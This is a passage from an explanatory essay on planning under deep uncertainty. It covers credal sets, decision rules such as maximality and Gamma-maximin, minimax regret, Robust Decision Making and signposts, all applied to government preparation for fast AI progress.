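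A box is easy to draw, but it can lose information. The economist whose estimates of the loss were 20, 40 and 80 gave at least a 50 per cent chance to a loss between 30 and 60. The box drawn from those estimates includes a distribution with a 45 per cent chance of a loss of 29, a 10 per cent chance of 40 and a 45 per cent chance of 62. Under that distribution, a loss between 30 and 60 has only a 10 per cent chance, which the economist had ruled out. Baudrit and Dubois warn that a box built from a possibility distribution or a belief function always contains many extra distributions like this one.

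Because these representations share one form, a planner can combine them in a single tree. One branch can have a precise probability, another a range and a third no limits, and the planner can still calculate the lower and upper probability of any outcome, as in the unemployment example.

If planners start from total ignorance, however, evidence may not narrow their range of probabilities. In the factory that makes two kinds of coin, each head multiplies the odds of the 0.9 kind by nine. If the starting probability of that kind could be anything from 0 to 1, it could still be anything from 0 to 1 after a hundred heads, because odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied by nine. If the starting range were 0.01 to 0.99, four heads would raise the lower probability to 0.985. Planners who expect to learn from evidence should therefore exclude the extremes if they can defend doing so.

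### The case for a range

A credal set is a convenient form for calculation. Many philosophers make the stronger claim that it is sometimes the right state of mind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A forecaster should prefer one probability to another only if there is a reason that favours it.
2. On some questions, the evidence excludes many distributions but does not favour any one of the rest.
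3. Neither symmetry nor intuition supplies the missing reason.
4. The forecaster should therefore keep all the distributions that remain.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects imprecise credences but gives an example of their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and more computing power would not help, because the evidence is so unspecific. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

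Defenders of precise probabilities mostly dispute the third step. One suggestion is to treat all the remaining distributions equally and use the middle of the range. But the middle depends on which quantity the forecaster averages, and the evidence gives no reason to choose one over another. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, a current programming speed-up of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder about 44 months away, and a speed-up of 2 puts it 21 months away. The midpoint of those times is 33 months, but the midpoint of the speed-ups, 1.52, gives 26 months.

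Intuition may justify giving a precise probability rather than a wide range. The best geopolitical forecasters give precise probabilities on murky questions and do better than chance, so their best guesses must contain information that a wide range would discard. The usual objection is that intuition is only as good as the feedback that trained it, and forecasters get little feedback on unprecedented events. Superforecasters were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress, which gives this objection some support. But they consistently erred in the same direction, and a range centred on the same guesses might have been wrong too.

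This dispute arose over the *AI 2027* forecasts. One critic described a modeller who has no reason to choose a median of 40 over one of 50. The critic would report the whole range from 40 to 50, but would still reject a median of 2060 for AGI as unreasonably late. An opponent answered that a range of probabilities is not a probability, that the critic was refusing to state a median, and that forecasters had coped fairly well with increasingly unprecedented events. The critic replied that such beliefs are still probabilistic, and that the range should widen gradually as events become less like past ones. Another participant agreed that nobody could determine the model's parameters precisely, but valued the model because it made its authors' reasoning explicit.

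A median can be a range when the forecast is a credal set, because each distribution in the set has its own median. For the committee of three, these medians run from November 2027 to January 2030. That range differs from the spread of dates within one distribution. The opponent's point about track records is harder to answer. The Brier score requires a single number, so a forecaster who says "between 0.1 and 0.8" gives others much less to test.

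A credal set also protects only against the doubts that its members represent. Every version of the AI Futures Project's model assigned a probability below 4 per cent to the acceleration that METR's report implied, so the upper probability across those versions would have been below 4 per cent too.

### Arbitrary edges and widening ranges

Critics of credal sets object that a range needs two arbitrary numbers where a probability needs only one. But the exact endpoints often do not matter, so a range makes a forecast less arbitrary, though still somewhat arbitrary. The government should prepare if the probability of fast progress is above 1/9, so it can act on "0.5 to 0.7" or "0.4 to 0.8" without choosing between them. The objection is stronger when an endpoint is near the threshold. A range of 0.12 to 0.6 settles whether to prepare and a range of 0.10 to 0.6 does not, yet few forecasters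 could justify choosing one over the other. They could treat the set itself as fuzzy and grade each distribution, but they would then have to defend the grades.

Another objection is that learning can widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the planner's sight. An official has seen how it landed and also knows whether a secret treaty exists, while the planner has no evidence about the treaty. The official says only whether the coin and the treaty match, where a match means either heads and a treaty or tails and no treaty.

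Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. If the treaty has probability x, the probability of a match is 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x), which is 0.5 whatever x is. The probability of heads is therefore 0.5x/0.5 = x after a report of a match, and 1 − x after a report of a mismatch. Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the planner knows in advance that either report will replace a precise probability of heads with total ignorance.

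This makes sense, because once the planner knows that the answers match, a bet on heads has become a bet on the treaty. But the effect on decisions is strange. Suppose the planner can pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, and judges the purchase by its lowest average gain. That gain is 0.1 before the report and −0.4 after either possible report, so the planner would refuse the ticket after hearing the report. This planner would therefore pay up to 0.1 not to hear a free and truthful report, which someone with precise probabilities would never do. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two possible remedies, which are to change the rule for updating and to exclude credal sets that can dilate.

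### Four rules for choosing

The planner with the ticket used one particular rule, and others are available. Suppose the government can say only that the probability of fast progress is between 0.05 and 0.6. It can wait or prepare at the same costs as before. It can also run a partial programme, with a total cost of 30 if progress is fast and 11.5 if it is slow. Finally, it can hire a dearer contractor, who would prepare equally well for 1 unit more. Huntley and Troffaes compare four rules that could apply here:

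- Interval dominance drops an option if its best average is worse than another option's worst average.
- Maximality drops an option if some other option has a better average under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility keeps an option only if it has the best average under at least one distribution in the set.
- Gamma-maximin looks only at each option's worst average and chooses the option for which this is best.

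| Option | Average cost | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 11.5 to 28 | keep | keep | keep | drop |
| Prepare | 12.9 to 17 | keep | keep | keep | choose |
| Partial programme | 12.4 to 22.6 | keep | keep | drop | drop |
| Dearer contractor | 13.9 to 18 | keep | drop | drop | drop |

Interval dominance keeps the more expensive contractor because the two cost ranges overlap. Maximality drops it because it always costs 1 unit more when both contractors are compared under the same probability. Formally, maximality drops X if, for some Y, the lower expectation of Y − X is above zero, while interval dominance drops X only if, for some Y, the lower expectation of Y exceeds the upper expectation of X.

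The partial programme is not the cheapest option at any probability of fast progress. But no single alternative is always better, because waiting costs more than the partial programme if fast progress is fairly likely, and full preparation costs more if it is very unlikely. A supporter of E-admissibility would ask what belief could justify choosing the partial programme, and a supporter of maximality might reply that a compromise needs no such belief. Every option that E-admissibility keeps is also maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance.

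Gamma-maximin nearly always selects a single option, but Huntley and Troffaes note the criticism that it is too conservative, because it considers only the least favourable distribution. The other rules often leave several options. This is different from a tie, which a small bonus for one option would settle. If the government cannot rank waiting and preparing, taking 0.1 off the cost of waiting leaves both acceptable, because each is still better under some of the probabilities.

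### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection to credal sets depends on how they guide a sequence of choices. A person whose probability for rain tomorrow runs from 0.1 to 0.8 will receive two offers, one straight after the other:

| | Rain | No rain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | $5 |

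The person knows about both offers in advance and will learn nothing about the weather between them. Anyone with a precise probability accepts at least one bet, since A is attractive below 0.6 and B above 0.4. With the wide range, maximality and E-admissibility make each bet optional when considered alone, and gamma-maximin rejects each. The person may therefore refuse both, although accepting both would have earned $5 for certain. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

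A stricter rule would avoid the problem, for example by having people bet as if their probability were the midpoint, 0.45. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of the range. If the evidence cannot justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify valuing a $100 ticket at exactly $45.

Elga's position allows two forecasters with the same evidence to hold different probabilities, each precise and reasonable. A credal set can then describe the range of reasonable opinions, even if it does not describe any one person's state of mind.

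Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about how people must handle a sequence of choices. A person who treats the two bets as one decision tree can compare four strategies: accept both, A only, B only, or neither. Accepting both is always $5 better than accepting neither, so maximality rules out "neither". The problem arises only if the person judges each bet separately.

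This answer makes the choice about B depend on a bet that is no longer available. Suppose the person refuses A and then considers B. Maximality has already ruled out the strategy of refusing both bets, so the person should now accept B. Someone with the same opinions who had never heard of A could refuse B. Elga's supporters can fairly ask why the earlier offer should matter.

The dispute matters in practice to people who want to help the distant future. If the effects of their actions have very wide probability ranges, maximality may permit almost anything. A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, relies on Elga to dismiss an argument that there is no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to another. That seems too quick, because Elga's bets are a reason to plan a sequence of choices as a whole but do not show which precise probability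 to adopt for a question with little evidence.

### The Lake District walk with a doubtful forecast

The walker who can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast is a good test of planning with credal sets. With precise probabilities, the newspaper was worth buying at any price up to 1.2. Huntley and Troffaes suppose instead that the walker trusts those probabilities only 90 per cent and that the other 10 per cent could follow any distribution, a model statisticians call contamination. A gamble's lowest possible average is then 0.9 times its average under the original probabilities plus 0.1 times its worst result.

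Suppose the walker does not buy the paper. Compared with leaving the waterproof behind, taking it gains 5 in rain and loses 5 in dry weather. The ordinary average of this difference is 0, so its lowest average is 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.5. The comparison in the other direction gives the same figure. Neither action beats the other under maximality, and a bonus of 0.1 for taking the waterproof would not change that. (Gamma-maximin would take the waterproof, because its lowest average is 12.25 and the alternative's is 11.75.)

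Even with the contamination, the forecast determines which choice is better. If the forecast is rain, taking the waterproof is better by at least 0.91 on average. If it is dry weather, leaving the waterproof behind is better by at least 1.26 on average. This rules out all of the four strategies that begin with buying the paper except "follow the forecast".

The walker now compares this strategy with the two that do without the paper. Following the forecast differs from always taking the waterproof only when the paper predicts dry weather. Before the price, the ordinary average of the difference is 0.4 × (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5) = 1.2. With contamination it can be as low as 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.58 or as high as 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.58. The comparison with always leaving the waterproof gives the same two figures:

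| Price of the paper | What maximality permits |
|---|---|
| Below 0.58 | Buy it and follow the forecast |
| 0.58 to 1.58 | Buy it and follow the forecast, or do not buy it and take or leave the waterproof |
| Above 1.58 | Do not buy it, and take or leave the waterproof |

If the paper costs 0.5, the walker should buy it and follow it, even though the walker could not rank the two actions without it. Imprecise probabilities can therefore support a definite plan, and information can be valuable because it allows options to be compared.

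In another of Huntley and Troffaes's examples, an oil prospector has only ranges for how rich a site is. The prospector can drill, leave, or pay $10,000 for a test first. After a bad test result, neither drilling nor leaving would beat the other. But being able to leave after a bad result saves at most about $2,100 on average, which is less than the test costs, so the only strategy that survives is drilling without testing.

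### When working backward gives the right answer

The walker worked back from the tips of the decision tree, and so never had to compare more than three of the six strategies at once. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) distinguish fixing every action at the start from leaving each choice until the planner reaches it, in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*. The two approaches agree for someone who maximises a precise average, but they can differ under other rules.

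Huntley and Troffaes prove that working backward through a decision tree selects the same strategies as comparing all strategies at the start if the planner uses maximality or E-admissibility. This holds for every tree, provided every event has a lower probability above zero. The result does not hold for interval dominance or Gamma-maximin.

The proof for maximality considers a later node where action X beats action Y under every distribution. If a full strategy includes Y at that node, replacing only that choice with X makes a difference only if the planner reaches the node. Since the node has a positive probability under every distribution, the new strategy beats the old one under every distribution, and the planner can safely drop Y early.

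Interval dominance compares each option's range of values separately, so including other branches can make ranges overlap that were previously apart. In one of Huntley and Troffaes's cases, X is worth 1 and Y is worth between 2 and 3, so a planner choosing between them at a decision node would drop X. If the planner has only an even chance of reaching that node, and otherwise gets a gamble worth between 1 and 3, the strategy with X is worth 1 to 2 and the strategy with Y is worth 1.5 to 3. These ranges overlap, so a planner who compares whole strategies keeps both. Interval dominance is still useful as a quick first filter, because working backward with it never removes a maximal strategy.

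The theorem does not guarantee that a planner who looks only ahead will behave well. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) gives an example in which a planner can take a sure 2 or go on to a second choice, between a sure 1 and a gamble whose average is 3 under one distribution and −3 under another. A planner who goes on may find the sure 1 acceptable and so finish with less than the 2 already refused. To avoid this, the planner has to remember which strategies the first comparison excluded, as with Elga's bets.

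If the probability ranges are wide, maximality rules out few strategies, and the list of those remaining can become too long to handle. Huntley and Troffaes also admit that maximality and E-admissibility sometimes allow a planner to pay for information that appears irrelevant.

### A plan that its own rule overturns

Gamma-maximin has a worse problem, because it can make a planner abandon a plan when nothing unexpected has happened. To take an example with the numbers from Ellsberg's urn, suppose that by 2035 AI progress will be stalled, led by private companies, or led by governments. A forecaster can defend a probability of 1/3 for companies, but cannot say how the other 2/3 divides between governments and a stall.

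If progress has not stalled by 2035, the government will set up a regulator, designed either for companies or for state programmes. The policy succeeds if the regulator suits whoever is leading. It also succeeds if progress has stalled, because no regulator is needed then.

| Plan | Probability of success, seen from today | Probability of success in 2035, if there is no stall |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator for companies | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
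| Regulator for state programmes | 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |

Today, Gamma-maximin chooses the regulator for state programmes, because its lowest probability of success is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the regulator for companies. If 2035 arrives without a stall, the probability that companies lead becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + g), where g is the original probability that governments would lead. This ranges from 1/3 (if g was 2/3) to 1 (if g was 0). The lowest probability of success is then 1/3 for the regulator for companies and 0 for the regulator for state programmes, so Gamma-maximin switches to the regulator for companies.

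The government has learned only that progress did not stall, which is the case its plan was made for. The 2/3 was certain because it combined "governments lead" with "progress stalls", and it stopped being certain once a stall was impossible. In the 2012 paper, Huntley and Troffaes give a tree with a similar reversal. At the start, one plan's lowest average is 0.5, against −0.2 for the alternative, but at the later node it is −0.4, against 0.

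This matters more for a plan that lasts decades than for a walk in the hills. Between now and 2035, the government would train inspectors and negotiate treaties for a regulator that it will later reject under its own decision rule. Other countries could foresee this and refuse to rely on the plan. A government that foresaw the switch would know that, without a binding commitment, its lowest probability of success is only 1/3. It would accept a commitment that tied its successors to the original plan even if making it subtracted up to 1/3 from the probability of success. Those successors, applying the same rule, would want to undo the commitment.

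Binding successors may still be reasonable. Huntley and Troffaes observe that a strategy chosen in advance depends on the planner's resolve, and that some people might accept one only if the planner cannot change course. A law or treaty can make changing course harder, but long plans also need revision as new options appear. If the right choice at each stage does not depend on the rest of the decision tree, officials in 2040 can solve just the part ahead of them; otherwise, they have to reconstruct what their predecessors believed about events that did not happen.

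Maximality does not force a reversal in this example. Both regulators are acceptable today and in 2035, so the government can choose one and keep it. But the rule provides no reason to choose one over the other.

Gamma-maximin also becomes consistent if the planner sets a separate range at each chance node and allows every combination. In this example, the probability of no stall runs from 1/3 to 1, and if there is no stall, the probability that companies lead also runs from 1/3 to 1. When these vary independently, the lowest probability that the regulator for state programmes succeeds is 0 from the start, so the government chooses the regulator for companies and never has to switch. But this method discards knowledge, because it allows the overall probability that companies lead to be as low as 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although the forecaster could defend a figure of exactly 1/3.

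## Planning for futures that have no probabilities

A credal set helps only if the planner can rule out some probabilities. The government cannot rule any out at the ambiguity node for its institutions. It can still estimate what each strategy would cost on each branch, compare the strategies in each future, and look for a robust one, which does acceptably well across many plausible futures.

### Worst cases and regrets

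Suppose AI progress is fast. Institutions may adapt unaided, adapt only with help, or fail whatever the government does. Preparing costs 10 units, as before. It cuts the loss to a quarter if institutions can adapt and makes no difference if they can't.

| Strategy | Adapt unaided | Adapt only with help | Fail either way | Highest cost | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
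| Prepare | 11 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 10 |

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the strategy with the best worst case, which here is waiting. (Gamma-maximin gives the same answer if the planner cannot exclude any probabilities.) Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, which means choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. A strategy's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best strategy for that future. Waiting has regrets of 0, 20 and 0, and preparing has regrets of 7, 0 and 10, so a planner using Savage's rule would prepare.

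The worst-case rule depends only on the future in which institutions fail. No strategy works in that future, so preparing only adds 10 units to the loss. The rule therefore favors doing nothing, even though people often associate worst-case thinking with precaution. Minimax regret excludes losses that no strategy could have avoided.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the climate and the economy, finds that the worst-case rule is often too conservative. It describes how, in 2012, Iverson applied minimax regret to DICE, a well-known model of this kind. Iverson treated three things as deeply uncertain: how strongly the climate responds to emissions, how much damage warming does, and how to weigh the environment against growth.

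Minimax regret has a different weakness, because adding an option that nobody wants can change its recommendation. Suppose an official proposes a ban on most uses of AI, with a loss of 50 units if institutions can adapt, with or without help, and 45 if they fail. If institutions fail, the ban is now the best strategy, so the regret of waiting rises to 15 and the regret of preparing rises to 25. The greatest regrets are then 20 for waiting, 25 for preparing and 46 for the ban, so the government would switch from preparing to waiting because of an option it rejects.

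The ban also shows that "robust" is ambiguous. i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* gives the word two meanings. It can mean that deep uncertainty has little effect on a plan's expected performance, or that the plan leaves little cause for regret however the future turns out. The ban is robust in the first sense because it costs about the same in every future, but not in the second, because it is a poor choice in two futures out of three.

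A simpler approach is to set a limit and count the futures in which each strategy stays within it. With a limit of 25 units, preparing is acceptable in two futures and waiting in one. The choice then doesn't depend only on the worst future, but this method treats all the listed futures as equally important.

### Robust Decision Making

Three futures are too few to test a national plan. Robust Decision Making, which researchers at the American research organisation RAND developed from the 1990s, tests strategies in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. Robert Lempert, one of its developers, also co-wrote the 2003 book that defined deep uncertainty. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025), he argues that prediction-based analysis can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

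Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, illustrates the method with the choice between carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The original study, from around 2000, went through these steps:

1. **Frame the decision.** The researchers compared four strategies: no action, taxes only, subsidies only, and both together.
2. **Simulate many futures.** They built a model of producers choosing between energy technologies, with 30 uncertain inputs. A search algorithm then found 1,611 very different combinations of inputs. Each had to reproduce the economic record of the previous fifty years, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.
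3. **Measure performance.** In each future, the regret of a strategy was the world economic output it lost compared with the best of the four.
4. **Find the conditions for failure.** Taxes alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise the combination did best.
5. **Revise and repeat.** The researchers ran another search, through inputs they had not yet examined, for futures that would contradict this result. They found none.

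The combination was not the best strategy in every future, but choosing it where taxes alone were better led to fairly small regrets, while the opposite mistake led to fairly large ones. The study therefore favoured the combination without putting a probability on any of the 1,611 futures.

In other applications, planners use the failures they find to design new strategies, which they then test. According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, they can repeat these steps until they have a good enough strategy. The method does not guarantee a single answer, and few studies have tested whether people make better decisions with it.

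All the simulated futures also come from the same model, so running more simulations cannot make up for what that model leaves out. The same is true of Cotra's model of AI progress.

### Finding where a strategy fails

Planners with thousands of results need a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails. Scenario discovery finds one with an algorithm, usually the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

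Suppose the government simulates its preparation programme in 1,000 futures, and the programme exceeds its cost limit in 200 of them. Two of the inputs are the number of years that regulators need to adapt and the share of jobs that AI can do. PRIM starts with a box containing all 1,000 futures, of which 20 per cent are failures. It tests cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5 per cent of the futures, from each end of each input's range, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. If none of the 50 futures in which regulators adapt fastest are failures, removing them raises the share to 200/950, or 21 per cent.

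After many such cuts, the box might contain only the 240 futures in which regulators need more than eight years and AI can do more than 40 per cent of jobs. If 180 of these are failures, the box has a density of 75 per cent (180/240) and a coverage of 90 per cent (180/200). Further cuts might leave 105 futures with 100 failures, which would raise the density to 95 per cent but lower the coverage to 50 per cent. Planners have to choose between a description that is nearly always right and one that includes nearly all the failures.

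Torres Lahoz and colleagues explain that the main alternative to PRIM divides the whole range of inputs into separate regions. It often does better on coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy.

The box gives the government a scenario relevant to its decision, since this programme is not enough under "slow regulators and wide automation". The 20 per cent failure rate depends on how the analysts spread their simulated futures, so it is not a probability of failure. It would probably have been higher if they had included more futures with slow regulators.

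### Signposts and adaptive pathways

Once planners know which conditions make a strategy fail, they can watch for them and change course. They do this by monitoring signposts, which are observable events or trends that show whether one of the plan's assumptions is failing. Adaptive pathways, which Dutch researchers developed for water management, extend this approach to a sequence of actions. Each action continues until conditions reach a tipping point at which it no longer meets the planners' goals. The planners then switch to another action that is still available. Events determine when the switch happens, so the planners do not have to forecast its date.

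In the example, suppose the government first spends 3 units on a pilot programme. If a signpost shows that institutions need help, it spends another 9 units, and the remaining loss is 12 because the help comes slightly late. If institutions turn out to be beyond help, it stops at the pilot.

| Strategy | Adapt unaided | Adapt only with help | Fail either way | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
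| Wait | 4 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Prepare | 11 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Pilot, signpost works | 7 | 24 | 63 | 4 |
| Pilot, signpost comes too late | 7 | 43 | 63 | 23 |

The pilot is never the best strategy, but it is always close to the best if the signpost works. If the signpost comes too late, the pilot has a higher maximum regret than waiting.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, suggests signposts for AI progress. It advises planners to revise any assumption of slow progress if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or does more than half of AI research. It recommends frequent monitoring, because yearly assessments would be too slow if AI changes as fast as some forecasters expect. It also recommends matching each signpost to a policy, so that actual job losses trigger support for workers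 and new AI abilities trigger security measures.

Signposts work less well if companies or governments hide the evidence. Drescher (2026) warns in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* that a signpost may then become visible only when it is already time to act. The measure of AI research in Sarma and colleagues' example has this problem, since the companies hold the best data. A government that cannot see the signpost in time has to do more of its preparation in advance.

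### A tree built without probabilities

In *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making*, Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) use a scenario tree to plan changes of course. The first decision is the same on every path, because the planner has not yet observed anything, and a contingent decision follows each observation. The planner works out every decision at the start but carries out only the first, and later follows the contingent decisions that match events.

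Shavazipour and Stewart treat each objective on each path as a separate objective, whereas an ordinary decision tree would average the results over the paths. With m objectives and p paths, the planner has m × p objectives to satisfy. One strategy beats another outright only if it is better on at least one of them and worse on none.

Many strategies usually survive that test. To choose among them, the planner sets a goal for each objective on each path. For objectives that should be as high as possible, the computer then looks for the strategy x that minimises

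max w(i,p) × [g(i,p) − f(i,p)(x)],

where f is the result for objective i on path p, g is the goal and w is the importance of missing it. A very small multiple of the sum of all the weighted shortfalls is added, so that the computer does not settle for a strategy that could be improved on one path at no cost to the others.

One example is an investor with €5 million and a choice of five funds. The economy may be in one of five states, from high to low inflation, and each state can be followed only by certain states. Starting from ordinary inflation, there are three possible states after one period and nine possible paths after two. The investor wants to keep as much money invested as possible but also to withdraw cash. Because each path has its own pair of objectives, there are six objectives after one period and 18 after two. With three branches each time, there would be 118,098 after ten.

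Shavazipour and Stewart compare this full tree with a cheaper method, the two-stage moving horizon. An investor using that method plans only as far as the next observation, carries out the first decision, waits to see what happens and then plans one step ahead again. The profits, in thousands of euros, were:

| First state, then second state | Full tree | Moving horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Stagflation, high inflation | 555 | −78 |
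| Stagflation, stagflation | 613 | 550 |
| Stagflation, ordinary inflation | 659 | 922 |
| Ordinary inflation, stagflation | 946 | 951 |
| Ordinary inflation, ordinary inflation | 1,373 | 1,353 |
| Ordinary inflation, deflation | 1,651 | 1,668 |
| Deflation, ordinary inflation | 1,741 | 1,582 |
| Deflation, deflation | 1,956 | 1,794 |
| Deflation, low inflation | 3,508 | 3,306 |

The investor wanted a profit of at least €500,000 on every path. The full tree achieved this, but the moving horizon lost money on the worst path. The full tree also earned more on six of the nine paths. Its greatest regret compared with the moving horizon was about €264,000, while the moving horizon's greatest regret compared with the full tree was €632,000.

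Shavazipour and Stewart conclude that looking further ahead produced the more robust plan, but the figures for the worst path support this less clearly than their conclusion implies. After stagflation, the full-tree investor moved most of the money into a fund that grows by 8 to 10 per cent in every state. The moving-horizon investor stayed in riskier funds, and high inflation followed. When they made these choices, both investors had the same three possible states ahead of them. The moving-horizon investor had slightly more money, about €5.02 million against €5.01 million, and so could have made the same switch. The loss therefore seems to come from how the method balanced the investor's goals at the second step rather than from a short horizon.

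The goals and importance weights partly serve the same purpose as probabilities in an ordinary tree. Raising the goal on one path makes a shortfall there count for more, just as a higher probability would. But the planner can defend a goal as a statement of what is wanted, without claiming to know what will happen.

In simulations from an earlier thesis, *Multi-objective optimisation under deep uncertainty* (Shavazipour, 2018), looking two observations ahead was usually better than looking one ahead, but the gains were "quite modest" over fewer than five stages. The gains grew over longer periods, and the extra computation seemed worthwhile beyond about ten stages. But Shavazipour doubts that anyone can list plausible scenarios for such distant stages. A planner can avoid that difficulty by looking a few steps ahead and updating the scenario tree as time passes.

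### Scenarios for AI

Several organisations have listed possible futures for AI without weighting them. In a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four:

- **Progress stalls.** AI stays near its level of late 2025. It quickly does tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
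- **Progress slows.** AI does clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days, and people review its important decisions.
- **Progress continues.** AI does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, under broad human direction.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own broad goals, although robots still mostly lag behind people.

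Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, reviewed the research and extended measured trends. For the fastest of their four paths, they assumed that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete would come 10 per cent faster than the one before. They assigned no probabilities because they thought the evidence could not exclude any of the paths. They also say that other paths are possible. For example, progress might be rapid until 2027 and then stop.

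The evidence behind these scenarios ended in October 2025. AI's recent results in mathematics have since ruled out the lowest path, in which AI stalls at its 2025 level, though it could still stall at a higher one. A list of unweighted futures needs regular revision too, even though it contains no probabilities that could turn out wrong.

RAND has looked more at how AI could affect power between countries. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight scenarios for AGI. They differ in whether a few centralised projects or many separate developers build AGI, and in how it affects the position of the United States. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off.

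These lists provide branches for a tree, but a planner still has to test strategies on them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose one in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons. A planner using Robust Decision Making would next simulate this strategy and an all-out race in many futures, and look for the conditions in which each fails.

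Drescher proposed in June that somebody build a model for such tests, and knew of nobody who was doing so for AI governance. The model would generate tens of thousands of futures from combinations of events. For example, China might blockade or invade Taiwan, the island's chip factories might or might not survive, and the United States might or might not have stockpiled chips. Research groups could then find out which of their policies fail and prepare alternatives. Drescher also warns that if many groups adapt the same model, they will all miss whatever it leaves out.

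No complete example seems to have appeared since. In August, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommended that governments use Robust Decision Making to choose which emergency capabilities to build, because building all of them would far exceed any realistic budget. The closest to a working model is *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, from a 2026 research programme. It simulates how AI development, public harm and regulation affect each other, and users can set the inputs. As a first step, somebody could run such a model thousands of times with different inputs and policies.

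### Whether the weights have really gone

Critics can object that choosing which futures to include is just another way of weighting them. A government that counts the OECD paths on which a policy works gives each of the four paths, including the fastest, a weight of one quarter. Hobbs and colleagues describe AGI and superintelligence as two variants of the fastest path. If the government listed these variants separately instead of as one path, the weight on very fast progress would rise from one quarter to two-fifths.

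This is a good objection to counting futures, but it is weaker against minimax regret and the worst-case rule, which give the same answer however many times a future appears on the list. Under those rules, the planner only has to decide whether a future is plausible enough to include, which is a much coarser judgment than assigning a probability. Planners can also let each side in a dispute add its own futures, so that nobody controls the list.

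Leaving out a future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including it without a probability may discard useful evidence. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed considered a wide range of paths plausible, but the abilities they expected by 2030 matched two of the four paths, "progress slows" and "progress continues". A planner who treats all four alike ignores this evidence.

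Another problem is that a far-fetched future can determine the choice. Suppose somebody adds a public backlash in which preparing costs 45 units and waiting costs 10. The greatest regret of preparing rises from 10 to 35, and minimax regret now favours waiting, even if almost nobody expects a backlash. In a discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a proposal for AI policy, a reader objected that the choice of worst cases was arbitrary. The author accepted this and agreed that very unrealistic worst cases would be counter-productive, but thought that methods for selecting scenarios could help.

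Planners can reduce the influence of remote futures by choosing the strategy that keeps its regret below a limit in as many futures as possible, but this brings back the problem of counting futures. They can also exclude futures that seem too far-fetched, but a planner who rejects the backlash as too improbable has used a probability, although a very rough one.

Probabilities come back into the analysis most obviously after scenario discovery. A minister who hears that the programme fails if regulators need more than eight years and AI can do more than 40 per cent of jobs will naturally ask how likely that is. Lempert responds by asking how likely it would have to be to change the choice. In the carbon study, he and his co-author drew a chart showing which strategy was better for each combination of two probabilities, one for serious climate damage and one for obstacles to the spread of new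 technology, so readers could look up the better strategy for their own estimates.

The government's threshold of 1/9 for fast progress was an answer of this kind, and its choice here also has thresholds. Preparing saves 20 units if institutions adapt only with help, but wastes 7 if they adapt unaided and 10 if they fail. Preparing has the lower average cost if the probability that they adapt only with help is above 1/3, and waiting does if it is below 7/27 (about 0.26), however the remaining probability is divided between the other two outcomes.

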